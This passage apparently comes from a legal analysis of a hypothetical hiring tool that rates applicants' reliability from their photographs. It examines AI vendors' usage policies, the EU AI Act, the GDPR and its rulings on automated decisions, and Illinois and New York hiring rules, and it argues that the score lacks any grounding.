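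Few employers have published such audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

### A recruiter's "reliability" score

Suppose a company with offices in Berlin, Chicago and New York buys a tool that rates each applicant's reliability from 1 to 10, using only the photograph on the application. The recruiter invites the highest-scoring applicants to an interview. The score is an ungrounded inference, because a portrait doesn't show whether someone turns up on time.

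The first obstacle is the model the tool is built on. An OpenAI model should refuse the request, and OpenAI's usage policies appear to forbid the product even if a human checks every score. Anthropic's policy would probably treat reliability as a form of trustworthiness and require notice or consent. It would also require a qualified reviewer and disclosure to the applicant. Google's policy would require human supervision. The tool's maker could avoid all three companies' terms by using an open model or by training its own on strangers' ratings.

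In Berlin, Article 5(1)(g) probably does not apply. The tool analyses faces, but reliability isn't one of the listed attributes. That would change if the tool first sorted applicants by apparent ethnicity or religion and used the result in the score. Article 5 also bans inferring emotions from biometric data in the workplace, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. The ban would cover a tool that marked applicants down for looking angry, but it might not cover one that only noted the absence of a smile, because the Act distinguishes emotions from visible expressions.

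The tool would still count as a high-risk system, and its maker would have to document its accuracy once those duties apply. There is little evidence in the available research that it would be accurate. Strangers' impressions of trustworthiness are only weakly related to behaviour, and a model that has learned those impressions would be unlikely to predict behaviour any better. Tests by Lehr and colleagues suggest such a tool would consistently favour certain faces, and an inattentive buyer could mistake that consistency for accuracy.

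The GDPR is a bigger obstacle for the recruiter, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. Personally approving each shortlist may not be enough to avoid this restriction. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A recruiter who always invites the top scorers draws strongly on the scores. Relying on applicants' consent is doubtful, because someone who wants the job can hardly refuse freely.

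An applicant in Berlin could also ask how the tool produced her score. In February 2025 the same court held that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. In her case, a truthful explanation would be that a program compared her face with faces that other people had found reliable. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, the company would have had to justify that method before using it.

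In Chicago, the recruiter would need a written release if the software scans face geometry and a court takes the broader view of the biometric law. The video interview law would not apply to a still photograph. Under the state's newer hiring rules, the company would have to tell applicants about the AI and would be liable if the scores disadvantaged a protected group. In New York, the tool would need an annual audit if it substantially replaced the recruiter's judgement.

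None of the American rules described here directly requires a company to show that faces reveal reliability. If the scores excluded, say, far more Black applicants than white ones, the company would have to show that the scores were related to the job. But if the tool misjudged people of every group equally, a rejected applicant would have few grounds to sue, provided that the company had met the notice and signature requirements.
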